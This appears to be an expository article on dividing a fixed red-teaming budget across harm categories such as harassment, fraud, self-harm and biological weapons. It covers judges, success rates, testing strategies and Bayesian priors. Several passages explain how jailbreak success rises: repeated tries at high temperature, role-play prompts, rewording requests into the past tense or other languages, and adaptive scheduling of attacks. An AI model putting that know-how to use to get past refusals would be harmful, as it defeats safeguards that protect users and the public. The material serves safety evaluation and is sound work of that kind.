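# How to divide a fixed red-teaming budget across harm categories

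## What is divided, and a worked example

Red teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it behave harmfully. The testers may be a developer's own staff, outside experts or other AI models. They usually test a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) or an agent, a language model that can also use tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early public record of the practice, came with a dataset of 38,961 attacks. The harmful replies in the dataset ranged from offensive language to subtler kinds of unethical help.

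People can ask a chatbot for something harmful in a practically unlimited number of ways, but testers have limited time and money. A team therefore has to decide how much effort to devote to fraud, self-harm, weapons and other categories. To make that decision with numbers, it first has to settle what counts as an attempt, a failure and a category.

### Attempts

An attempt is one test conversation or task, from the tester's first message to the verdict on what the system did. The simplest attempts are one prompt and one reply, while others build up over several turns. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, give the example of a tester who wants a model to claim that the health effects of Agent Orange were overstated. The tester first asks for an essay on the terrible harm the chemical did, then for one taking the other side.

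People write some of these attacks by hand and language models write others. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) also describes a mixture, in which people write a first set of prompts and a model generates more from them. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) lays out the steps of a fully automated attempt. A program picks a risk category and a style of attack. One model, the Challenger, writes the test prompt, sometimes starting from a known case, and notes what safe behaviour would look like. The Target, the system under test, replies. If the Target is an agent, it works with mock tools that record its calls and never touch a real mailbox or file system. A third model, the Judge, decides whether the Target failed. The program stores the result and begins the next round.

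In what follows, an attempt is one try with one verdict, so five tries at the same request use up five attempts. This matters because the measured success rate depends on how many tries each request gets. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a test that ran ready-made attacks against each harmful request until one worked or five had failed. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with attacks ordered by past success, the first attack worked on 36% of requests, and at least one of the first five worked on 77%. Both rates are fine to report, but they measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) criticise a published comparison in which one attack method got 392 tries per request and its rival got one. A request that works only one time in a hundred will work at least once in 392 independent tries with probability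 $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 0.98.

### Judges

A judge is the person or model that grades the attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues write it as a function $J$ that takes the prompt and the reply and returns 1 if the attack succeeded (so the system failed) and 0 otherwise. The simplest judge is a list of phrases such as "I cannot help with that", which counts the attack as a success if the reply contains none of them. Others are small classifiers trained to spot harmful text, language models with written grading instructions, and human readers. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). They found that 51% used classifiers, 46% used language-model judges, 18% used phrase matching and 17% used human graders, often in combination.

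These judges disagree about the same text. Wan and colleagues collected 520 replies from Meta's Llama-3 and ran eight automatic judges over them. One classifier classified 1.9% of the replies as successful attacks, and another classified 7.7% that way. Wan read the same replies by hand and counted 5.0%, but this is one person's reading under one written guideline, so it is a reference point rather than the truth. For judges that give a score, the success rate also depends on the cutoff. With the same scores from 1 to 5, counting everything from 3 upwards gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only the top score gave 1.3%.

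The errors were concentrated in particular categories, which could mislead anyone dividing effort among them. The classifier with the low count missed 16 of the 26 replies that Wan had marked as successes, and 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The classifier with the high count flagged 34 replies that Wan had not, nearly all of them refusals, mostly of requests about making bombs or weapons. A team using the first classifier would therefore think its model safer on misinformation than it is, while a team using the second would overestimate its model's problem with weapons.

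In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found a similar unevenness among six language-model judges. The judges were fairly consistent on violence but much less so on advice in regulated fields such as finance, where one judge called most replies unsafe on the ground that a model should not give such advice at all. A bad score in a category can therefore come from the system or from the judge, and more attempts with the same judge will not show which.

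### Categories and their borders

A harm category is a class of harmful behaviour that the team treats as one unit when it divides its effort. There is no natural list of them. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12, including violent crimes, privacy, hate, and suicide and self-harm. CART also has 12 by default, but they are mostly ways a system can go wrong, such as prompt injection (text from an untrusted source that overrides the system's instructions) or an agent's gradual expansion of its own permissions. If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent after a role-play prompt, it has failed in one AILuminate category and arguably in two of CART's.

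Overlap of this kind is hard to avoid by design. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an effort to make the categories of AILuminate's forerunner mutually exclusive. A year later Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, accepted that a reply to a prompt from one category may break the rules of one or more others, and told human graders to decide only whether it breaks any. Zhang and colleagues assign each test one primary category and allow secondary tags. Either approach works if each attempt is counted once, under the category it was aimed at. The failure rate for "fraud" is then the rate at which attempts aimed at fraud produce a failure, even if the output is occasionally hate speech.

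How the categories are defined also changes how the budget is split. AILuminate treats fraud as one example of financial crime within its "nonviolent crimes" category, which also covers arson, drug offences and hacking. It splits harassment across three categories: threats and intimidation fall under nonviolent crimes, sexual harassment under sex-related crimes, and demeaning people for their personal characteristics under hate. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven classes so that each has enough training examples, and acknowledges that the regrouping loses information.

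The number of attempts each harm gets can depend heavily on which level of a taxonomy a team uses to divide its budget. The safety taxonomy in *Opir* (2026) has 16 categories at the top level, 126 at the next and 854 at the finest. Suppose a team has 1,000 attempts to test a system and divides them equally among the categories at one level. At the top level, toxicity gets about 62 attempts, and so does biological, medical and environmental harm. At the finest level, toxicity gets about 48 because it has 41 labels, while biological, medical and environmental harm gets about 207 because it has 177.

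People also tend to choose equal division. In the survey behind *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), the most common ideal budget gave each heading 25% when there were four headings and 20% when there were five. If red teams do the same, whoever writes the list of categories largely determines how the budget is divided.

### The budget and the allocation problem

Suppose there are $H$ categories and the team can afford $n$ attempts. The allocation problem is to choose a number of attempts $n_h$ for each category $h$ so that

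$$n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_H = n .$$

Each attempt used on one category is unavailable for the others. Which division is better depends on whether the team wants to find failures or estimate how often they occur.

Attempts are the natural unit when software does the attacking. Zhang and colleagues gave each of their text-based runs 1,000 rounds and each agent run 3,200. With human testers the scarce thing is more often hours. Ahmad and colleagues describe external red teaming as expensive in both time and money, and they expect that testers will need more and more knowledge to judge what capable models produce. OpenAI brought in scientists, for instance, to assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Most adults can recognise a threatening message, but far fewer people can tell whether a laboratory protocol would work, so an hour or a dollar buys fewer attempts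 in some categories than in others. If an attempt in category $h$ costs $c_h$ and the team has $B$ to spend, the constraint becomes

$$c_1 n_1 + c_2 n_2 + \dots + c_H n_H = B .$$

Sometimes attempts are easy to generate and grading is the bottleneck. The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses 6,642 human labels, 2,370 of them made by the researchers. One of the attacks they studied makes as many as 10,000 attempts at a single request, too many for people to read every reply. The researchers therefore showed people only the replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. This was sensible because most of the other replies were plain refusals, but people never saw any harmful reply the judge had marked as safe. A team in this position has two budgets to divide, one of attempts and a much smaller one of labels.

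### Four categories and 1,000 attempts

The following example is invented, and later calculations use the same numbers. A team has 1,000 attempts, each at the same cost, to divide among four harm categories.

| Category | Usage share | Failure rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Fraud | 0.30 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Self-harm advice | 0.19 | 0.02 | 20 |
| Biological weapons help | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

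The usage share is the category's fraction of all conversations that touch on one of these four subjects. Those conversations would be a small part of a real chatbot's traffic. The failure rate $p$ is the probability that an attempt, drawn from some stated distribution of attempts in that category, produces a failure. Severity is the harm that one failure does, measured relative to one harassment failure. A real team would not know the failure rates, but the table includes them so that we can check how well a given split would do.

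The severities are the most subjective numbers in the table. No measurement can show that one case of help with a biological weapon is as bad as 1,000 cases of harassment, and a reader could reasonably choose 100,000 instead. The choice of scale also matters. The Judge in CART rates severity from 1 to 5, so a weapons failure can count for at most five times as much as a mild insult.

Three reasonable-sounding rules for dividing the 1,000 attempts each put a different category first. If the team follows past scores, harassment comes first, because the system fails there one time in five. If it follows severity, biological weapons help comes first by a factor of 50, even though it has the best score of the four. A third rule sends the effort wherever the team knows least, which the table doesn't show because it depends on what the team has already tried. Suppose the team has made hundreds of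 attempts in every category except self-harm advice, where it has made five, all without a failure. At the true failure rate of 0.02, the probability of five clean attempts is $0.98^5$, about 0.90. But if the rate were 0.20, as bad as harassment, five clean attempts would still happen about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The team can hardly tell the two cases apart, so the third rule puts self-harm advice first.

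Moving a border between categories changes the answers again. If the team merges the last two rows into one category, "danger to life", the new category has a usage share of 0.20 and a failure rate of about 0.019. The average severity of its failures is about 23, because nearly all of them are self-harm failures, and the severity of 1,000 no longer appears in the table. If the team then draws its attempts in this category in proportion to usage, only one in 20 will concern biological weapons.

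The judge can also distort the table. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, if a judge catches a fraction $t$ of the real failures and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the harmless replies, the measured success rate will on average be $tp + f(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true rate. A judge with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$ would be very good by the standards of the studies above. With that judge, the measured rate for harassment is about 0.19, close to the true rate of 0.20. For biological weapons help, the measured rate is about 0.011 when the true rate is 0.001. That is about eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten of the flagged failures are false alarms.

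### The variance of a yes-or-no outcome

Several of the methods for dividing a budget need a measure of how much the outcomes within a category vary. Let $X$ be 1 if an attempt produces a failure and 0 if it does not. The mean of $X$, its average over very many attempts, is

$$1 \cdot p + 0 \cdot (1-p) = p ,$$

which is the failure rate itself. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. With probability $p$ the outcome is 1, at a distance of $1-p$, and with probability $1-p$ it is 0, at a distance of $p$. So

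$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p) .$$

The standard deviation is the square root, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which brings the measure back to the same units as $p$.

The variance is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.25, and shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, where the result is nearly always the same. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.40 for harassment, 0.30 for fraud, 0.14 for self-harm advice and about 0.032 for biological weapons help. The standard deviation falls with the failure rate, but much more slowly. The failure rate for harassment is 200 times that for biological weapons help, but the standard deviation is less than 13 times as large. The standard deviation is therefore larger relative to the failure rate in categories where failures are rarer. It is twice the rate for harassment and about 32 times the rate for biological weapons help.

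This variance is a property of the category, so testing does not reduce it, but the team's uncertainty about $p$ shrinks as attempts accumulate. The team can know almost nothing about a category with a tiny variance because nobody has tested it.

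## Finding failures and measuring failure rates

A red team may want to find failures that nobody knew about, preferably severe ones, so that the developer can fix them. It may instead want to measure a failure rate, in which case it succeeds if its estimate is close to the true rate, even if it finds nothing new. Both goals involve sending attempts and counting results, but a run that is good for one is often bad for the other.

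*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an attack program mainly on the vulnerabilities it finds, including how many distinct, confirmed ones it finds per unit of time, how severe they are, whether they recur in independent trials, and how much they differ from known attacks. A program can do well on all of these measures even if its attempts are unlike any real user's conversations.

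For a measurement, the source of the attempts matters a great deal. If $\hat p$ is the estimate and $p$ the true rate, the usual measure of error is the average squared distance between them, which splits into two parts:

$$E[(\hat p - p)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(\hat p) + (E[\hat p] - p)^2 .$$

The first part, the variance, shrinks as the team makes more attempts, but the second, the squared bias, stays the same if all the attempts come from the wrong population.

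Finding failures and measuring failure rates can require opposite allocations of the budget. In the worked example, a team that wants to find a case of biological weapons help could put all 1,000 attempts in that category, and would find at least one case with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.63. If it divided the attempts by usage share, the category would get 10 and the probability would be about 0.01. But a team measuring the overall failure rate, weighted by usage, could almost ignore the category, because it contributes $0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001$ to a total of about 0.134.

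### Two runs that each serve one goal

Suppose a tester finds a role-play prompt that makes the system write a phishing email, then sends it 200 times with small changes of wording, and all 200 versions work. The developer now has a serious, repeatable failure to fix and plenty of examples for testing the fix. But the run is useless for estimating how often the system fails on fraud, because it gives an attack success rate of 100% when the true failure rate is 10%.

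The 200 results also carry far less information than their number suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics to prompts that are near-copies of each other. If attempts come in groups of $m$ and the outcomes within a group have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ attempts are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

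independent ones. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, about 29% of the nominal sample remains. For a single group of 200 whose members always succeed or fail together, $\rho = 1$ and the effective sample is one attempt.

Suppose the team draws 1,000 prompts at random from ordinary traffic and the system handles all of them safely. If the system failed on 1% of that traffic, the probability of a clean run would be only $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so the result is strong evidence that the failure rate on that traffic is below 1%. But the team has found nothing to repair and has barely tested the four categories. If one ordinary prompt in 1,000 touches on any of them, the sample contains about one such prompt. The system in the worked example, which fails on one harassment attempt in five, would then pass the test with probability 0.87.

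A deliberate search that finds no failures is hard to interpret for other reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that risks may be high even when a red team has found none, and that results depend on who the testers are, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they make.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the model's failure rate on hard test cases and estimates its failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI built the hard test set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. On the harassment part, GPT-5.5 avoided an unsafe reply 82.2% of the time, a failure rate of 17.8%. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply. It estimated that about 0.056% of turns would break its harassment policy.

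The first figure is about 300 times the second, partly because the hard set contains only conversations chosen to test harassment, while the traffic estimate covers turns on every subject. OpenAI cautions that error rates on the hard set do not represent average traffic. However, the hard set is much more efficient for finding problems to fix, since 1,000 random turns would contain fewer than one harassment failure on average. OpenAI again reported how the model handled challenging requests from production and from human red-teamers when it released the later GPT-6 Astra.

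### Debug testing and operational testing

Software engineers were arguing about the same choice long before chatbots. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call the two approaches debug testing and operational testing. Debug testing uses inputs that seem likely to make the program fail. Operational testing draws inputs at random from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the program will receive in use. Only a small minority of companies used operational testing. But followers of one development method, Cleanroom, largely gave up debug testing, arguing that operational testing finds failures in proportion to how much they matter.

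Earlier studies had mostly compared the methods by how likely each was to produce at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues compared them by delivered reliability, which is how rarely the program fails in use after the testers have fixed everything they found.

Their model divides a program's faults into failure regions. A failure region is a set of inputs that a single repair would fix together; for a chatbot, it might be all the requests that one jailbreak unlocks. Region $i$ has a failure rate $q_i$, the probability that an input in ordinary use falls in it, and a detection rate $d_i$, the probability that a debug test does. The model assumes that testers notice every failure, that regions do not overlap, and that each repair removes exactly one region and breaks nothing else. A region then survives $T$ debug tests with probability $(1-d_i)^T$, and if it survives it adds $q_i$ to the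 program's failure probability. The expected failure probability after testing and repair is

$$\sum_i q_i(1-d_i)^T \ \text{ for debug testing, and } \ \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^T \ \text{ for operational testing.}$$

With a single region, debug testing does better than operational testing when $d > q$, meaning that the tester's hunches hit the region more often than chance would. If debug tests cost more, so that the same money buys either $T_D$ debug tests or $T_R$ operational tests, then for small rates debug testing does better when $d\,T_D > q\,T_R$.

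With several regions, a method can find many more faults than another and still leave a less reliable program than the other would. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare". In an invented example, a program has one important region with a failure rate of 0.01 and 99 trivial ones with a rate of 0.000001 each. Each debug test hits each region with probability 0.001. After 300 tests, the debug tester has found and repaired about 26 regions on average, and the operational tester about one. Yet the expected failure probability has fallen from 0.0101 to only 0.0075 with debug testing, compared with 0.0006 with operational testing. The one region the operational tester finds is nearly always the important one, which the debug tester misses with probability 0.74.

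Debug testing does better when the tester's hunches lead to a fault that matters. In an example from the paper, a program has 20 failure regions, each in its own part of the input space. The largest has a failure rate of 0.001, and the other 19 each have a rate of 0.0001. Debug testers divide their tests equally among the 20 parts, much as a red team might divide attempts equally among harm categories. A test in the right part hits the largest region with probability 0.05, but hits each of the others with probability only 0.00001 because they are so subtle.

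| Tests | Expected failure probability, debug | Expected failure probability, operational |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

At 400 tests, debug testing delivers the better program, although operational testing is slightly more likely to have found at least one failure (0.69 against 0.64). Beyond about 1,318 tests, operational testing delivers the better program, because the debug testers have almost certainly repaired the largest region by then and further debug tests achieve almost nothing. The better method therefore depends on the size of the budget, and a team may benefit from changing methods partway through.

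The tester more likely to find a failure can also be less likely to meet a fixed standard. Another example in the paper has one region with a failure rate of 0.01 and five with rates of 0.001 each, and the goal is to reduce the total from 0.015 to 0.01 or less. That requires finding either the large region or all five small ones. A debug tester runs six tests, one aimed at each region, with a probability of 0.5 of hitting each small region and 0.01 of hitting the large one. The debug tester has a 0.97 probability of finding at least one region, compared with 0.09 for an operational tester running six tests. But the debug tester has a 0.041 probability of reaching the goal, compared with 0.058 for the operational tester.

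Average failure rates can hide another weakness of debug testing, which is that it can leave large failure regions in some programs. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) calculated results for a population of programs with different faults. In one example, debug and operational testing reached the same average failure rate after 16,384 tests, but about 10% of the debug-tested programs still had at least one large failure region, compared with practically none of the operationally tested programs.

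These models use chosen numbers, so they show what can happen but not how often it happens. They also need some adjustment for red teaming. Frankl and colleagues measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures in use, not by how bad the consequences are. By that standard, help with biological weapons would be one of the trivial regions. They suggest applying the analysis separately to each level of severity, and at the most severe level the case for hunting is strong. When failures are extremely rare in use, operational testing has almost no chance of finding one, so debug testing is the only method with some hope of improving the system, though it still cannot demonstrate that the system has become safe enough.

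The assumption of clean repairs is also doubtful for language models. Kaur points out that a model that learns to refuse one wording may have learned only a surface pattern. Attackers have got round such refusals by putting a request in the past tense or in another language. It is therefore worth using some attempts after a repair to test variants of the known jailbreak and see how much of the failure region the repair removed.

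### What an attack success rate estimates

Operational testing gives an estimate of reliability because the operational profile defines what the tester is estimating. Attack success rates often lack any such definition. Chouldechova and colleagues compare them with survival rates in a drug trial, which matter mainly for what they imply about patients outside the trial. An attack success rate likewise estimates some quantity beyond the attacks actually made, and three choices define that quantity:

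- a goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$, from which the harmful requests come;
- conditions, such as what the attacker knows about the system and what resources the attacker has;
- success criteria $s$, which settle exactly which replies count as harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues call the three together a probabilistic threat model. In the simplest case, where the attacker sends each request once and unaltered, the quantity is

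$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(L(P);P) = 1\big],$$

where $P$ is a request drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ and $L(P)$ is the system's reply. A change in any of the three choices can change $\alpha$ while the system stays the same.

A comparison of two attack success rates must then meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the quantities behind the rates. For example, it makes no sense to judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. The second is measurement validity, which means that the test measures those quantities accurately. This requires prompts that represent $\mathcal{D}$ and a judge that agrees with $s$.

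Comparisons of attack methods often lack coherence because the methods get different numbers of tries. In the published comparison that gave one method 392 tries per request and its rival a single try, the reported success rates were 89% and 31%, respectively. To measure how much repetition alone can raise the success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Meta's Llama 2 models under many sampling settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under nearly all of them, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

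An average success rate doesn't show how the successes are spread across requests. Imagine two systems that each comply with 20% of harmful requests on the first try. One always complies with the same fifth of the requests and refuses the rest, so after 49 tries at each request it has still complied with only 20% of them. The other has a one in five chance of complying with any request on each try, so after 49 tries it has complied at least once with nearly 100% of them. Higher temperatures moved Llama 2 towards the second pattern.

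Repeating a plain request can sometimes work as well as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best method reached 88% and most stayed below 60%. The figures are only roughly comparable because that study used a different judge. Still, a jailbreak that needs 50 tries should at least succeed more often than repeating the plain request 50 times.

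Readers cannot always convert a published failure rate into the one they need. In an example from Kaur, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2%) drew a harmful response from its Claude 2 model. But Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, and readers cannot work out from the report what share of all 1,640 replies were harmful. That share would be closer to what users experience.

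Even when two success rates estimate the same quantity, the measurements may not be valid. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten "political activities" prompts from the study of 17 jailbreaks, which had reported success rates above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models. They found that compliance would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one prompt, arguably for seven, and not at all for two. They also show that a judge with 80% accuracy on each of two systems can produce measured rates of 60% and 46% when the true rate for both is 50%.

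A team that divides its budget by past scores has to compare harm categories, and these comparisons are especially unreliable because test designers rarely match the difficulty of prompts across categories. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a system a novice's test on adult content and a graduate's test on hate. A low score on hate may then reflect only the harder test. The comparison makes sense if the prompts in each category represent real users' requests, because the rates then measure how often the system fails in each category in practice.

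None of this applies to a team that only wants to find failures. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can serve as an existence proof, which needs only one good example, however the tester found it. But if the team later calculates a failure rate from what it found, the rate will be too high, because a search that concentrates on what has already worked oversamples failures.

### Choosing the target distribution

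A team that wants to measure a failure rate must decide which population of requests the rate should describe. For ordinary users, a developer can sample its own logs. For attackers, a serious objection is that no stable population exists. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) makes this objection for computer security in general. Attackers drop methods that fail, may learn from one another, and invent attacks that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start. The probability of each kind of attack keeps changing, so security never has the fixed operational profile that reliability engineers rely on.

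Littlewood and colleagues also offer a partial reply. Even an ordinary program's reliability depends on its environment, and an analyst can likewise describe a threatening environment and measure security within it. They suggest measuring the average effort an attacker needs for a breach, including money, time and skill. A threat model in Chouldechova and colleagues' sense describes such an environment for a chatbot. It might specify requests for help with fraud, drawn from a given list and sent by someone who sees only the system's replies and tries each request up to 50 times. The failure rate under those conditions is well defined, and a team can estimate it without knowing what every real attacker will do.

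This reply justifies the measurement for the stated attackers, but applying the result to real attackers still rests on an assumption. Kaur gives an extreme example in which all the failures lie among requests that the test almost never draws but real users almost always send. In that case, a test that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

There is little public evidence for checking that assumption. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real chatbot queries, and found that prompts within the benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still be close to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, and thinks building one should come before enlarging existing benchmarks.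 Developers have their own logs, but these record what people sent to earlier models. OpenAI describes its traffic-based estimates for GPT-5.5 as experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

Any single target is open to dispute, so a team can calculate the rate for several. The table gives these rates for the system in the worked example, on the assumption that every request in a category has the same chance of success and that repeated tries are independent.

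| Weight given to the four categories | One try per request | At least one success in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Usage shares | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Equal shares | 0.08 | 0.67 |

All four numbers describe the same system, so a team should choose which one to report before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick the most convenient. The choice also affects how the categories compare. With one try per request, the system fails on harassment requests 200 times as often as on requests for help with biological weapons. With 50 tries, it fails on nearly every harassment request and about 5% of weapons requests, so the ratio falls to about 20. The one-try rate can therefore greatly understate the weapons risk from someone who keeps trying.

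## Past scores, uncertainty and severity as reasons to test

### Low past scores

A red team finds the most failures per attempt where the system has failed before. In the worked example, finding a harassment failure takes five attempts on average, a fraud failure 10, a self-harm failure 50 and a biological weapons failure 1,000. Testers therefore need fewer attempts in a low-scoring category to collect examples for making and checking a repair. Ahmad and colleagues list known problem areas, expected gains in capability and expected uses of the system among the things that can set a red team's priorities.

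Testing the categories with the worst past scores means testing for failures the team already knows about. If 200 of the last 1,000 harassment attempts succeeded, another 1,000 will probably produce about 200 more, many of them repeats, and the developer may already have decided on a repair. The lowest of a dozen scores is also likely to be low partly by chance, or because that category had harder prompts or a stricter judge.

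Low scores go out of date, too. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from an early version can be obsolete once the developer has improved the system or added safeguards. A team that follows the old scores will then put most of its effort into the category the developer has just fixed, and do little testing of a category that the same update made worse, because its old score is still good.

### Turning an old score into a prior

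A team can use an old score without trusting it fully. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, which describes a belief about the failure rate $p$ by giving each value between 0 and 1 a density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Its mean and variance are

$$\frac{a}{a+b} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)} .$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are called pseudo-counts because they behave like counts of failures and safe outcomes. If the team starts from $\text{Beta}(a,b)$ and sees $s$ failures in $n$ attempts, its belief becomes $\text{Beta}(a+s,\ b+n-s)$. A team with no opinion can start from $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, the flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely.

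Suppose an earlier version of the system failed on 40 of 200 harassment attempts. Starting from a flat prior, the distribution for its failure rate becomes $\text{Beta}(41, 161)$, with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.028. That distribution is reasonable for the old version but far too narrow for a retrained one.

Statisticians who analyse clinical trials have the same problem with data from earlier trials. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, review several ways of discounting such data. The simplest, the power prior, raises the likelihood of the old data to a power $w$ between 0 and 1. For counts this just multiplies them by $w$, so $s_0$ failures in $n_0$ old attempts give

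$$\text{Beta}\big(1 + w s_0,\ 1 + w(n_0 - s_0)\big),$$

and the old data count as about $w n_0$ attempts. With $w = 0.1$, the 200 old attempts count as 20. The belief is then $\text{Beta}(5, 17)$, with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.087.

The choice of $w$ matters once new results arrive. If the retrained system fails on 2 of 50 new attempts, the estimated failure rate is 0.17 with the old data at full weight, 0.10 with $w = 0.1$, and 0.06 if the team ignores the old data.

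There is no formula for how much a retrained model resembles its predecessor. Chen and colleagues describe a version that gives $w$ a prior and updates it using the new data. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves for a broad class of models that, as data accumulate, the learned $w$ goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but does not converge to one even if they agree perfectly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) finds approximately the same limit on pooling for simple counts of successes. Discounting the old data too much seems safer than trusting it too much when a model has changed in unknown ways.

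Another option in Chen and colleagues' review is to mix an informative prior with a vague one. Suppose the team gives equal weight to $\text{Beta}(41,161)$, which assumes nothing has changed since the old test, and to a flat prior, which ignores the old score. After 2 failures in 50 new attempts, the weight on the old score falls from 0.50 to about 0.10, and the estimated failure rate is 0.07. With 10 failures in 50, which matches the old rate, the weight would instead rise to about 0.86. This method suits red teaming well because a repair often either works or has no effect.

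### Past success rates against live feedback

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, from October 2026, measures how well old results carry over to new requests. For the tests described earlier, which allowed up to five tries per request, the researchers had a library of 30 attacks and took each attack's past success rate from 50 other harmful requests.

One method kept to a fixed order, by past success. Another, Thompson sampling, started from the same rates but also learned from results. It gave each attack a Beta distribution with

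$$a = \kappa r + \epsilon, \qquad b = \kappa(1 - r) + \epsilon,$$

where $r$ is the attack's past success rate, $\kappa = 5$ and $\epsilon = 1$. An attack that had worked 20% of the time therefore started at $\text{Beta}(2, 5)$. Before each request, the program drew a plausible success rate for every attack from its distribution and tried the attacks in order of the draws. Afterwards it updated the distributions of the attacks it had tried. Setting $\kappa$ to 5 means that past results count as only five attempts, so new results can soon outweigh them.

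The table shows the percentage of requests on which an attack worked against GPT-5.2, on the first try and within five tries.

| Defence added to GPT-5.2 | Fixed order: first try / five tries | Live feedback: first try / five tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 / 77 | 43 / 78 |
| Reconstructing the intent of the request | 12 / 62 | 25 / 62 |
| Checking that replies are consistent | 27 / 51 | 26 / 55 |
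| Screening by a separate model | 3 / 19 | 5 / 25 |

Past success rates clearly helped. With no added defence, trying the attacks in random order worked on only 5% of requests at the first try and 19% within five. But the old ranking was a poor guide once a separate model screened the conversation. The attack ranked first dropped out of the top ten, and the one ranked seventh became the most successful. The stale ranking does not explain all of the fall from 77% to 19%, because the defence also made every method less successful. Even the best method in the study, which combined past rates and live feedback with a language model's advice, reached only 35% against this defence.

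Using live feedback lowers first-try success when the old ranking is still good. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro with no added defence, the fixed order worked at the first try on 92% of requests and Thompson sampling on 86%. Against Gemma-4-26B, the figures were 59% and 50%. Thompson sampling sometimes tries an attack only because there is little data on it, which wastes tries if the attacks that ranked highest before still work. However, it works fairly well without old results. Starting from flat priors on GPT-5.2, it succeeded on 40% of requests at the first try and 64% within five.

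These experiments divided tries among attacks rather than harm categories. They support using old scores as a weak starting point when searching for failures. They don't show how quickly the failure rates of whole harm categories go out of date or how to measure those rates.

### Spread of outcomes and ignorance of the rate

The advice to test where uncertainty is high can mean two different things, because uncertainty can come from chance (aleatoric) or from ignorance (epistemic). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and a question about Swahili. More study won't help anyone predict how a fair coin will land. Someone guessing whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" may be just as unsure, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

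Outcomes in a harm category can vary widely even when the team knows the failure rate precisely, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a team has made 5,000 attempts in a category and half of them produced failures. The standard deviation of the outcomes is 0.5, the largest possible, but the team knows the failure rate to within about $0.5/\sqrt{5000}$, or 0.007. In another category, the team has made five attempts and none produced a failure. Starting from a flat prior, its belief about the failure rate is $\text{Beta}(1, 6)$, with a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The team is about 17 times as uncertain about the second category's failure rate, although individual outcomes there are probably more predictable.

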